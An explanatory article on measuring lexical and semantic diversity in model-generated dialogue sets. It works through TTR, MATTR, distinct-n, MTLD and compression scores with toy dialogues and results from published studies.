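# Diversity metrics for generated dialogue sets: type-token ratio, MATTR, self-BLEU and embedding similarity

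## What diversity scores for a set of dialogues are meant to measure

A diversity score measures how much the texts in a collection vary. People compute such scores for dialogue sets generated by a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to find out whether the conversations really differ or are slight variations on a few. Four commonly used scores are the type-token ratio, its moving-average version (MATTR), self-BLEU and the similarity of text embeddings, all of which can be computed without a human reader.

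Dialogue sets come from companies as well as universities. Chung and Freienthal (2026) at Zendesk, a customer-service software company, generated 10,000 customer-support dialogues in each of four languages for *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*. Privacy is a frequent motive for generating dialogues. For *SafeTalkCoach*, Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated talks between parents and teenagers about sexual health, which few families would agree to have recorded. According to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), generated counselling sessions already serve as training data, simulated patients for trainee counsellors, and benchmarks. Outside health care, *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) covers dialogues that complete a task such as booking a flight, open-ended chat, and conversations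 in which someone looks for information.

Models generate repetitive dialogues when given little guidance. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning*, Zhu and Yang (2026) had a simulated user and a simulated assistant talk about one scenario without further guidance, and some of the dialogues were identical. After they gave each user an identity and a history of actions, the number of distinct topics rose from 65 to 83, and the most frequent topic appeared four times instead of ten.

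### Why sameness does harm

Low diversity most clearly hurts training. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, Stolte and Fetzer (2026) trained a model to read a medical conversation and fill in the matching form. The model got 64.8% of the fields right after training on deliberately varied dialogues, compared with 57.5% after training on dialogues from a plain prompt. The varied dialogues differed from the plain ones in several ways, including personas, settings and the order of topics, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

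*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) varied diversity more cleanly, though in school mathematics problems rather than dialogues, by changing only the number of original problems the generator started from. When it started from one problem, every new problem was a variant of that one. Measured diversity correlated with how well a small model performed after training on the generated problems.

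Averages can also hide which cases suffer from low diversity. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) studied requests to models that operate other software. They warn that asking for queries about share prices will probably produce only popular ticker symbols, such as AAPL for Apple, so it remains unknown how a model trained on those queries would handle an obscure company. Training on their more varied dataset gave an accuracy about 7 points higher on a public benchmark than training on equally large datasets from two rival methods. For conversations, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that most of the value of synthetic data lies in rare and difficult cases, such as a disclosure that escalates or a confusion that never clears up, which ordinary generation produces least often.

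Repetition also makes test sets less useful, since a set that repeats one situation a hundred times is close to a single test. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) points out that test cases developers prepare in advance catch the problems they expected. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) presents DIVERT, a method that branches a conversation at chosen points and has the simulated user reply differently in each branch. For the same number of conversations, DIVERT exposed failures in more tasks than standard reruns did, and additional reruns had diminishing returns.

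Simulated users stand in for customers while developers test an assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all talking to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were uniformly pleasant. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and kept only 1.0% of its turns short, compared with 29.0% for people. Uniformity is probably not the whole cause of the inflated success rate, because simulators also volunteered all the relevant information at the start, and more varied phrasing would not change that.

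Switching to another model does not help much either. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators and found that most behaved like one another, although combining two that complemented each other came closer to real users than either alone. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found little variety among individuals. Two simulated users differed from each other by little more than one simulated user differed from one occasion to another, whereas real people were easier to tell apart.

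### Four short dialogues and some vocabulary

Four invented customer-service dialogues serve as a running example. They are in lower case and without punctuation to make the words easy to count. A slash marks a change of speaker. In each dialogue, the agent opens, the customer states a problem and the agent replies.

| Dialogue | Text | Main difference from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | hello how can i help you today / my parcel is late / i am sorry i will check | |
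| B | hello how can i help you today / my refund is late / i am sorry i will check | content |
| C | good morning what do you need / the package has not arrived / apologies let me look | wording |
| D | hello how can i help you today / my parcel is late / that is not our problem goodbye | course |

A token is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a type is a distinct word. The line "i am sorry i will check" has six tokens but five types, because "i" comes twice. A lemma is the dictionary form shared by a word's inflected forms. For example, "am" and "is" in dialogue A are two types with the single lemma "be". Counting types instead of lemmas makes little difference in English, but in a language such as Finnish, where one noun takes many case endings, a program that counts each inflected form as a new type will report variety that comes from the grammar.

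An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The phrase "my parcel is late" contains three 2-grams: "my parcel", "parcel is" and "is late". When n is 2 or more, shared n-grams show that two texts reuse phrases and not only single words.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The model that Stolte and Fetzer used produces 1,024 numbers for each text. A good embedding model should place "my parcel is late" near "the package has not arrived", even though they share no words. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, measures how close they are. For example, the two-number embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle, so their similarity is 0.

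### Wording, content and course

Dialogues can differ in their words, their topic, and how the conversation unfolds and ends. B shares 16 of A's 17 tokens but is about money instead of a delivery. C covers the same problem as A in the same order, but shares only the word "you" with it. Comparing the dialogues by shared words would make B look like a near copy of A and C look like a new conversation. However, B is the more useful addition for someone training an assistant to handle refunds.

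*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) distinguishes diversity of form, or wording, from diversity of content. It illustrates the difference with two sets of five replies that people wrote to a question about what the asker had missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in one set, which include "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", differ in both form and content. The replies in the other set differ only in form, since "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and the remaining three all convey that little happened.

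Their replies are single sentences, whereas dialogues can also differ in the course the conversation takes. D has the same opening and complaint as A, but in D the agent refuses to help. A set in which every agent apologises and checks contains no such case, however many products the customers complain about. Tabarsi and colleagues found this pattern when they asked a model for several parent and teenager talks in one prompt. The points discussed changed, but the interaction was almost identical each time.

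Varying the facts is therefore a weak guarantee of diversity. The form behind Stolte and Fetzer's medical conversations allows roughly 8.56 × 10¹⁹ combinations of answers, but they caution that changing the facts need not make a conversation feel different. They added a planner that reorders the topics, which yielded about 3,800 distinct patterns in 50,000 draws. The number of patterns is closer to what a listener would notice than the number of combinations.

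A dialogue's ending can also be misleading. Gong and colleagues compared generated counselling sessions with human ones and found that the generated patients often end in a plausible state but reach it in an implausible way. Real distress may linger, ease or return. In a generated session, the patient may suddenly feel better halfway through because the generation procedure put the change there. A model trained on such sessions may learn when patients recover without learning which replies help them.

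Some generators are designed to track different kinds of difference separately. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026), from Tencent, describes a system that writes spoken dialogues with interruptions. It stores earlier conversations in two memories, one for the order and timing of conversational acts and one for topic and meaning. It then tells the model not to repeat what is in either. A single memory would miss some repetition, because two conversations can share ideas but differ in rhythm, or paraphrase each other with few words in common.

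The comparison by Mehri and colleagues shows most clearly how much the choice matters for measurement. When they compared the raw text of simulated and real conversations, every simulator looked close to real users, but the gap was large when they compared a model's descriptions of how each user behaved (how the user asks, reacts and supplies background). The second comparison depends on the describing model, so they checked the method with 15 annotators, who saw three descriptions at a time, two of which the method had grouped together, and picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

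### Inside one dialogue and between dialogues

Diversity is a property of a set, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that a single entity cannot be diverse. For dialogues, the set can be either the words in one conversation or the conversations in the collection. *Multi-Novelty* (2025) draws a similar distinction for single responses.

Dialogues can be repetitive internally and still differ from each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models talked to each other without instructions, and many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps. If one such conversation got stuck on thanks and the next on farewells, the two would still differ from each other. The reverse case is easier to overlook, because each conversation in a set may be lively even when they are all the same.

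Suppose a set consists of ten copies of dialogue A, which has 17 tokens and 15 types. A per-dialogue score, which is computed for each dialogue and then averaged, is the same for this set as for A alone, so it cannot reflect the copying. A pooled score, which is computed on all the dialogues joined together, does reflect it, because the joined text has 170 tokens but still only 15 types.

When dialogues are pooled, the share of new words falls as the set grows, even if no two dialogues resemble each other, because words such as "i" and "is" recur in every conversation. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 50 model answers to a question with about three human ones, so a pooled ratio of n-grams would have shown a large difference from the sample sizes alone. The study instead compared texts pair by pair and averaged the results. With cosine similarity between texts from the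 same model, that average is the intra-model similarity.

### What the four metrics do

- The type-token ratio (TTR) gives the number of types as a share of the number of tokens, and a higher value means more variety.
- The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the mean TTR over all windows of a fixed number of tokens, and again higher means more variety.
- Self-BLEU is the average n-gram overlap of each text in a set with the other texts in it, so a lower value means more variety.
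- Embedding similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the dialogues, and here too lower means more variety.

TTR and MATTR measure only variety in wording. They describe single dialogues if you average the scores of each dialogue, or the whole set if you pool the text before scoring. Self-BLEU and embedding similarity compare dialogues with one another directly.

Whether a higher embedding score means more or less variety needs checking in each publication. Tabarsi and colleagues subtract the similarity from 1, so a higher score means more variety. Chung and Freienthal report cosine similarity and describe low values as a sign of template-like dialogues, which is backwards for a plain cosine, where low values mean more variety.

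## Type-token ratio and text length in Hausa and Fongbe dialogues

The main weakness of the type-token ratio (TTR) is that it falls as a text gets longer, even if the speaker keeps talking in the same way.

Every token adds one to the number of tokens, N, but only a word that has not yet occurred adds one to the number of types, V. The common words soon come up, and those still missing are mostly rare. Heaps' law, an empirical rule about vocabulary growth, describes this as

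V = K·N^β

where K and β are constants that depend on the text and β lies between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by N gives

TTR = V/N = K·N^(β−1)

The exponent β−1 is negative, so TTR falls as N grows. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, fitted the law to six collections of books, web pages and tweets in English, Spanish and Turkish, each with more than a billion words. They found β between 0.53 and 0.61. At those values, a text ten times as long has 34% to 41% of the original TTR. TTR falls more slowly in short texts because few words have recurred yet, so these values can't simply be used to correct the TTR of a 50-word dialogue.

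### A measure from the 1940s

Researchers have long known that the share of different words drops as a text gets longer. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites Carroll (1938), *Diversity of vocabulary and the harmonic series law of word-frequency distribution*, as one of the early works on this effect. Mann (1944), in *The Quantitative Differentiation of Samples of Written Language*, also relies on Carroll for this point and credits the term "type-token ratio" to Wendell Johnson, who directed the research at the University of Iowa.

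Mann asked 24 patients with schizophrenia and 24 high-scoring university freshmen to write their life story in at least 2,800 words. She calculated the type-token ratio (TTR) of each 2,800-word sample in two ways, over the whole text and as the average of its 28 segments of 100 words. The freshmen's median was about 0.33 for the whole text and 0.72 for the segments, and the patients' medians were about 0.28 and 0.67. Both scores cover the same words, so the gap between them comes from the length of text measured. Mann concluded that TTRs are comparable only when the number of tokens is constant. Averaging over segments is an early form of the moving window in MATTR.

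The ratio also depends on the counting rules. Mann split "didn't" into two words and counted "mine" as two types if a writer used it both as a noun and as a pronoun. A program that only splits text at spaces would get different scores from the same pages.

### TTR of the example dialogues

Dialogues A and B each have 15 types in 17 tokens, a TTR of 0.88. Dialogue C has 15 types in 15 tokens, a TTR of 1.00. The per-dialogue mean is 0.92. Together, the three have 30 types in 49 tokens, so the pooled TTR is 0.61. Nearly all of the drop comes from B, which adds only one new word ("refund") to A's vocabulary.

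Adding exact copies of A to the set barely moves the per-dialogue mean, while the pooled score collapses:

| Copies of A added | Tokens in the set | Per-dialogue mean TTR | Pooled TTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 66 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 219 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1,749 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The pooled score would also have fallen, though less steeply, if the 100 new dialogues had all been different. A low pooled TTR is therefore evidence of copying only when compared with the TTR of another set with about the same number of tokens.

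Pooling dialogue A with B, which has a new problem, gives a type-token ratio of 16/34 = 0.47. Pooling A with C, which has new wording, gives 29/32 = 0.91, almost twice as high. Pooling A with D, where the agent refuses to help, gives 20/34 = 0.59, but only because the refusal contains five words that A lacks. A refusal that used only words already in A would add no types.

TTR also doesn't measure how evenly repetition is spread across words. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues give an example of three ten-word texts in a language of two words. All three have a TTR of 0.2, although the more frequent word makes up half of the first text and nine-tenths of the third. In a dialogue set, a stock phrase that opens every reply may therefore lower TTR no more than the same amount of repetition spread over many words.

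### Hausa and Fongbe

Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) report a real case in which TTR is misleading in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*. They wanted to know which prompts get the most usable text out of commercial models in two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Hausa has at least 80 million speakers and a fair amount of text online. Fongbe, a language of Benin, has about 2 million speakers and very little text online.

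They wrote 25 prompts for each of six tasks, among them stories, practical texts such as letters and recipes, and dialogues. The dialogue prompts asked for everyday conversations, professional exchanges, family discussions, interviews and negotiations. Each prompt went once to GPT-4o Mini and once to Gemini 2.5 Flash in each language, which makes 600 calls in all. The prompts themselves were in English. For the dialogue task, the results were as follows:

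| Model and language | TTR | Words per dialogue | Types per dialogue | Recognised as the right language | Usable words per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Hausa | 0.92 | 20 | 18 | 76% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini, Hausa | 0.58 | 190 | 108 | 100% | 190.0 |
| Gemini, Fongbe | 0.88 | 23 | 20 | 12% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini, Fongbe | 0.46 | 145 | 66 | 60% | 80.8 |

Gemini's dialogues have a much higher TTR in both languages, but Adjovi and colleagues call this "largely an artifact of output length". A dialogue of 20 words leaves little room for repetition. Gemini's are hardly longer than dialogue A, which has 17 tokens and also scores 0.88, and almost half of the Hausa ones fell short of the study's minimum of 20 tokens.

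A rough calculation suggests that text length alone could produce a gap about as large as the one in Hausa. Under Heaps' law, a fall in type-token ratio from 0.92 at 20 words to 0.58 at 190 words requires a β of about 0.79. The median ratios for Mann's freshmen at 100 and 2,800 words imply a similar β, about 0.77, but the languages and text lengths differ, so the two values are only loosely comparable.

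The Fongbe gap is steeper, and length alone would explain it only if β were about 0.65, so something else probably contributes. One possible cause is the language of the dialogues, since a language-identification program recognised only 12% of Gemini's 25 Fongbe dialogues as Fongbe. None of the 25 was both long enough and in the right language, so the TTR of 0.88 comes from a set with zero usable words.

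#### Vocabulary counts and their own bias

GPT-4o Mini's Hausa dialogues contain 108 types on average, compared with 18 for Gemini's. Over all six tasks, Adjovi and colleagues report 13,895 unique Hausa words for GPT-4o Mini and 3,977 for Gemini. The Fongbe totals are 8,478 and 2,427, so GPT-4o Mini uses 3.5 times as many unique words as Gemini in both languages.

Those totals match the average vocabulary per text multiplied by the number of texts, so a word that occurs in all 150 Hausa texts counts 150 times. If GPT-4o Mini had written the same dialogue 25 times, the dialogue task would still have added about 2,700 "unique" words to the total. The real number of different words must be smaller, and the factor of 3.5 may also be wrong.

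Even a correct count of types would not show which model varies its words more, because the number of types rises with text length, just as TTR falls. GPT-4o Mini is clearly the better source of text in these languages, but it is still unclear whether it also uses more varied words.

GPT-4o Mini's Hausa output allows a fairer comparison because its dialogues and its topic-switching texts, which start on one subject and move to another, both average 190 words. The dialogues have a TTR of 0.58 and the topic-switching texts 0.63, a difference that length can't explain. With 25 texts per task, it could partly be chance, though a conversation that stays on one subject plausibly reuses more of its words.

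### Low scores from broken text

According to a handout on text statistics from Covington Innovations, a low TTR can come from staying on one subject, a small vocabulary, or frequent repetition of words and phrases, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Repetition in generated text can mean that the model got stuck in a loop. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write passages for translation tests in Aymara and Bemba, two languages with little text online. All three models' passages had lower TTRs than human-written ones in the same languages. The researchers classed a text as degenerate if it had at least ten repeated 4-grams. This applied to 22.3% of the texts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.8% of those from GPT-4.1 and none from Claude Opus 4. The notably low TTRs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 often came from degenerate texts.

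Looping and a limited vocabulary call for different remedies. Discarding the affected texts removes loops, but filtering will not improve the Bemba of a model with a small Bemba vocabulary. Xu and colleagues found that the three models had very similar TTRs in English, so the problem is tied to languages the models handle poorly.

Repetition loops don't seem to explain GPT-4o Mini's low TTR in Hausa and Fongbe. Adjovi and colleagues also measured repeated 4-grams and repeated sentences, and the rates stayed below 0.06 in every condition. This makes it more convincing that text length explains the low scores, as they argue. Measuring repetition takes little compute, and a low TTR is hard to interpret without it.

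### Pooled and per-dialogue scores in simulated interviews

*Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* reports several versions of TTR for simulated Japanese interviews about travel and about sweets. Each set has 100 interviews, and the scores cover only the simulated user's side. The baseline set uses ten hand-written personas (short character descriptions) for ten interviews each. A second set uses 100 model-written personas for one interview each. The two travel sets are almost equally long, at 42,260 and 42,784 words, so their scores are comparable.

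The per-dialogue TTR barely changed with the new personas, going from 0.373 to 0.384 for travel and from 0.444 to 0.437 for sweets. The TTR of content words, the words that carry the subject matter, rose from 0.106 to 0.122 for travel and from 0.109 to 0.133 for sweets. This second score is calculated over all 100 interviews together, so it drops when the same persona mentions the same trip to Taiwan ten times. The copies of dialogue A had the same effect, but more extreme.

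The study also reports a TTR defined over all words in the whole set, but the figures don't look pooled. In one set, the two halves have 8,406 and 7,683 unique words, and the whole set has exactly their sum, 16,089. The halves are both Japanese interviews about travel, so they must share many words, which a pooled count would include only once. Evidently the program counted unique words within each dialogue and added up the results, much as in the Hausa and Fongbe study. This explains why the set's supposedly pooled TTR, 0.378, is practically the same as its per-dialogue mean, 0.379. Anyone who computes a pooled TTR can check it by splitting the set in two and confirming that the halves' vocabularies add up to more than the whole set's vocabulary.

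The content-word scores pass that test, and they also show how strongly TTR depends on set size. The full set of 100 interviews has a content-word TTR of 0.112, while its halves score 0.161 and 0.162. Someone who published only one half would report a score more than 40% higher for the same kind of dialogue.

Length within a dialogue had an equally misleading effect. In the travel interviews, users with wordy personas averaged 50.7 words per utterance and those with terse personas averaged 21.3. The wordy users had a lower per-dialogue TTR (0.323 compared with 0.401), which the study suggests is because wordy speech contains more fixed phrases. But when the study averaged TTR over segments, as Mann did, the wordy users scored higher (0.746 compared with 0.696). Length therefore explains their lower per-dialogue TTR better than fixed phrases do, and their speech was more varied over equal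 stretches of text.

### Distinct-n

Chatbot papers often report a pooled TTR under the name distinct-1, which is the number of different words in a set of replies divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 is the same ratio for 2-grams, and distinct-n is the ratio for n-grams of any length.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced the distinct-1 and distinct-2 scores because the chatbots of the time gave dull answers. In a model trained on film subtitles, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of all output. The researchers changed how the model chose its replies, penalising answers that would fit any message. On Twitter conversations, this raised distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.051 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. An older system based on machine translation had even higher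 scores, 0.098 and 0.351, but human judges preferred the new system's replies, so a high distinct score doesn't guarantee good replies.

New wording still scores higher with longer n-grams. If 2-grams can't cross a change of speaker, dialogues A and B together contain 28 of them, of which 16 are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.57. Dialogues A and C together contain 26, all distinct, so the score is 1.00.

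Li and colleagues divided by the number of tokens "to avoid favoring long sentences", but this favours short ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, using sets of 2,000 sentences at different lengths. Some sets came from film subtitles and others from an artificial source that drew words with fixed probabilities. The score fell sharply as sentences got longer in both kinds of set. Only the length changed in the artificial sets, so the fall can't reflect duller language. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's distinct score by shortening its replies.

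Liu and colleagues proposed a correction that replaces the total number of tokens with the number of types one would expect from a maximally varied source. Suppose a language has M words, all equally likely. The chance that one particular word is absent from a text of N tokens is (1 − 1/M)^N, so the expected number of types is M·(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N). The corrected score is

V / [M·(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)]

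In a test with ten chatbots on a set of everyday conversations, correcting the score raised its rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62. On film subtitles, the correlation rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. Two of the chatbots had tied under the original score. After the correction, the one with longer replies scored higher, and human raters had also rated it higher. But ten chatbots is a small sample for a correlation, and on Twitter data the corrected score still declined for longer texts.

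The correction also does very little for a single dialogue. Liu and colleagues set M to 30,522 for their artificial text, so a text of 100,000 tokens should contain about 29,400 types, and the corrected score is more than three times the plain ratio. A dialogue of 190 tokens should contain 189.4 types, almost one per token, so GPT-4o Mini's Hausa dialogues would keep their TTR of 0.58 and Gemini's 20-word exchanges would still look far more varied. The formula treats all words as equally likely, but real speakers repeat "the" and "is" long before they run out of vocabulary. For dialogues of unequal length, it is safer to compare stretches with the same number of tokens, as Mann did with segments and MATTR does with a moving window.

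## Moving-average type-token ratio in human and machine writing

Covington and McFall presented the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2010). A window of fixed size moves through the text one token at a time, a program calculates the TTR at each position, and the average of these ratios is the MATTR:

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_W) / (W·n), with W = N − n + 1

N is the number of tokens in the text, n is the number of tokens in each window, W is the number of windows, and V₁ to V_W are the numbers of types in each window. The windows overlap, unlike Mann's segments.

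Dialogue A has 17 tokens, so a window of 5 has 13 positions. In 11 of them all five words are different, and the TTR is 1.0. The other two windows, "late i am sorry i" and "i am sorry i will", contain "i" twice and score 0.8. The mean is 12.6/13, or 0.97.

### Choosing a window

MATTR depends on the window size. Dialogue A also has an "i" in its opening line, eight tokens before the next one, and a window of 5 is too short to include both. A window of 10 includes both and lowers the MATTR to 0.94. A window of 17 covers the whole dialogue and gives the plain TTR, 0.88. MATTR scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same window size.

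Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, suggests a window of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and a larger one, up to the length of the shortest text, for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary. According to Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, the usual window is 50 words. The R packages quanteda.textstats (*Compute the Moving-Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*) and koRpus (*MATTR*) default to 100. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, compared several measures that reduce texts to a common length and found that all of them were sensitive to the length chosen.

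If a text is shorter than the window, there is nothing to average, and some programs return the plain TTR instead, which brings the length effect back. With a window of 50, Gemini's 20-word Hausa dialogues would get a plain TTR and GPT-4o Mini's much longer ones a true MATTR, so the same column would mix two different measures. It is safer to choose a window that fits the shortest dialogue, or to leave out the dialogues that are too short and report how many there were.

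### Repetition outside the window

Word order within a window doesn't affect MATTR. Covington (2008), in *Text Statistics*, warns that statistics based on word counts can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". MATTR also doesn't count repetitions further apart than the window length, which is the more serious limitation for dialogue sets.

Ten copies of dialogue A joined together have a pooled TTR of 0.09. Their MATTR with a window of 5 is 0.98, slightly higher than for a single copy, because no window that crosses from one copy into the next contains a repeated word. A window of 50 gives a score of 0.30, which reveals the copying, but only because the window spans almost three copies. If the copied dialogue were 500 tokens long, a window of 50 would never contain the same passage twice. MATTR calculated separately for each dialogue, like any per-dialogue score, does not detect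 the copying.

Words near the ends of a text also affect MATTR less than words in the middle, because they fall in fewer windows. In dialogue A, "hello" falls in one of the 13 windows, while "today" falls in five. Bestgen shows the effect with a text of five tokens, four of them the same word, and a window of 3. The MATTR is 0.44 if the odd word comes first or last and 0.67 if it is in the middle, although the vocabulary is the same. In an artificial text of 200 tokens with 48 words that occur only once, moving those words from one end to the middle raised the score from 0.176 to 0.338. Real texts are less extreme, but in 180 texts by learners of Italian, words that occurred only once were more common at the ends in some texts and in the middle in others. In dialogues, greetings and farewells, where stock phrases are likely, therefore influence the score less than the middle of the conversation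 does.

To score a whole text, Bestgen recommends HD-D instead of MATTR. HD-D is the average TTR of all possible samples of n tokens from anywhere in the text, so it weights every token equally and reflects distant repetitions. MATTR is better for measuring nearby repetition or plotting how vocabulary changes over a long text.

### MTLD

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) counts how many tokens it takes for the TTR to fall to a fixed value, whereas MATTR measures the TTR over a fixed number of tokens. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010) describes MTLD as the mean length of word strings that maintain a set level of variation.

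A program reads the text and updates the TTR after every token. When the ratio drops below 0.72, the program counts one stretch and restarts the TTR calculation at the next token. An unfinished stretch at the end counts as a fraction, (1 − TTR)/(1 − 0.72). The program divides the number of tokens by the number of stretches, does the same with the text reversed, and averages the two results.

MTLD needs no window, but it works poorly on very short texts. The running TTR of dialogue A stays well above 0.72, so the whole dialogue is one unfinished stretch. It counts as 0.42 of a full stretch, which gives an MTLD of 17/0.42, or about 40 tokens. That is more than twice the length of the dialogue, so the score is an extrapolation. Dialogue C repeats no words, so its fraction is zero and its MTLD is undefined.

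For ten copies of A, the MTLD drops to about 21, because a stretch of 21 tokens reaches from one copy into the next. In copies of a long dialogue, most stretches would end before the next copy began, and the score would hardly change. MTLD is therefore as local as MATTR, but the length of its stretches depends on the text.

### ChatGPT essays compared with human essays

MATTR can show whether models vary their words more or less than people do within a text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* found that the models varied them more. The researchers gave an English exam question 30 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT and once to each of 240 people from an online recruitment service. The question asks whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation and requires at least 250 words. The participants' education ranged from high school to a doctorate, and half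 were native English speakers. The researchers used a 50-word window and counted lemmas instead of word forms.

| Writer | Essays | Tokens per essay | MATTR as printed | Printed value divided by 50 | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 240 | 273 | 38.49 | 0.77 | 16.39 |
| ChatGPT, all versions | 120 | 466 | 42.99 | 0.86 | 6.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 468 | 41.28 | 0.83 | 8.65 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 543 | 41.52 | 0.83 | 8.23 |
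| GPT-4.5 | 30 | 350 | 44.18 | 0.88 | 5.81 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 501 | 44.97 | 0.90 | 4.81 |

The study defines MATTR as a mean TTR, which can't exceed 1, but its printed values do, so they are evidently the number of different lemmas in a 50-word window. They can't be percentages, because Mann's writers scored far above 0.38 even over stretches twice as long.

Dispersion measures how often a word recurs within 20 words of its last use. Despite the name, a lower value means that repetitions are further apart and the text is more varied, so ChatGPT's lower dispersion is consistent with its higher MATTR. Covington suggested in 2008 that the distance from each word to its next occurrence might be more revealing than TTR, and the results from the essays support this. The researchers trained a classifier on the four measures that don't depend on length. It correctly identified 70 of 72 test essays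 as human or machine, and dispersion contributed most to its accuracy, ahead of MATTR.

Length doesn't explain the result. ChatGPT's essays were much longer, which should lower their plain TTR, but their average number of types divided by their average number of tokens is still about 0.54, compared with about 0.48 for the human essays. The human writers are a more likely source of bias, since they received a flat fee and, the researchers suggest, may have hurried. Neither education nor native language made a measurable difference to the human writers' scores, which the researchers think could be because the topic was general.

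The human essays varied more in MATTR from one to another, though. The standard deviation was between 1.6 and 2.1 lemmas within each group of 30 people, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 within each ChatGPT version. Each version's essays had varied vocabulary, but the amount of variety was unusually similar from essay to essay. MATTR doesn't show whether the essays also shared arguments or phrases.

The models in this comparison are now out of date. GPT-4.5, the newest large model tested, came out in February 2025. The two newer versions were further from human writing than the two older ones, but four versions from one company are too few to establish a trend.

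### News summaries and compression

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, came to a different conclusion about MATTR. They had six models, all released by 2023, summarise 500 articles from each of two news collections. They compared these summaries with the articles themselves, the first three sentences of each article, and reference summaries by journalists. They joined all the texts from each source into a single text before calculating MATTR.

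They also measured how well gzip, a standard compression program, could compress each joined text. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means less variety. In a second version, they replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, before compressing the text. This detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ. For example, Dialogues A and B become identical because "parcel" and "refund" are both singular nouns.

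These are the values for one of the two collections, CNN/Daily Mail:

| Source | Words per text | MATTR | Compression ratio | Compression ratio, parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 0.837 | 2.615 | 5.544 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 0.856 | 2.369 | 5.497 |
| Reference summaries | 52 | 0.875 | 2.277 | 5.330 |
| StableLM | 133 | 0.792 | 2.724 | 5.940 |
| Mistral | 115 | 0.831 | 2.499 | 5.621 |
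| Llama-2 | 107 | 0.820 | 2.543 | 5.684 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 0.846 | 2.452 | 5.644 |
| Flan-T5 | 64 | 0.833 | 2.453 | 5.608 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 0.853 | 2.361 | 5.463 |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that MATTR detected no differences between human and model texts here, while part-of-speech compression detected the most. The MATTR column doesn't support the first claim, since all six models score below the reference summaries. The table's stated rule is to mark a model as less diverse if it scores worse than a longer human text. By that rule, MATTR and part-of-speech compression each mark five of the six models. The exceptions are StableBeluga for MATTR and GPT-4 for compression.

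In the other collection, XSUM, Flan-T5's summaries and the journalists' have the same average length, 21 words, but their scores differ clearly. Flan-T5's summaries have a MATTR of 0.756, compared with 0.877 for the journalists', and a part-of-speech compression ratio of 6.222, compared with 5.409.

#### How length comes back

Shaib and colleagues found that all TTR-related scores correlated strongly with text length, even MATTR, which should be independent of it. This may be because the texts were joined before scoring. A window that crosses from one summary into the next covers two unrelated stories, so it repeats fewer words, and this happens more often when summaries are short. If the window was 50 words, about 94% of the windows in the reference summaries crossed a boundary, compared with 37% in StableLM's summaries. The same would happen with joined dialogues, so MATTR should be computed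 for each dialogue separately and then averaged.

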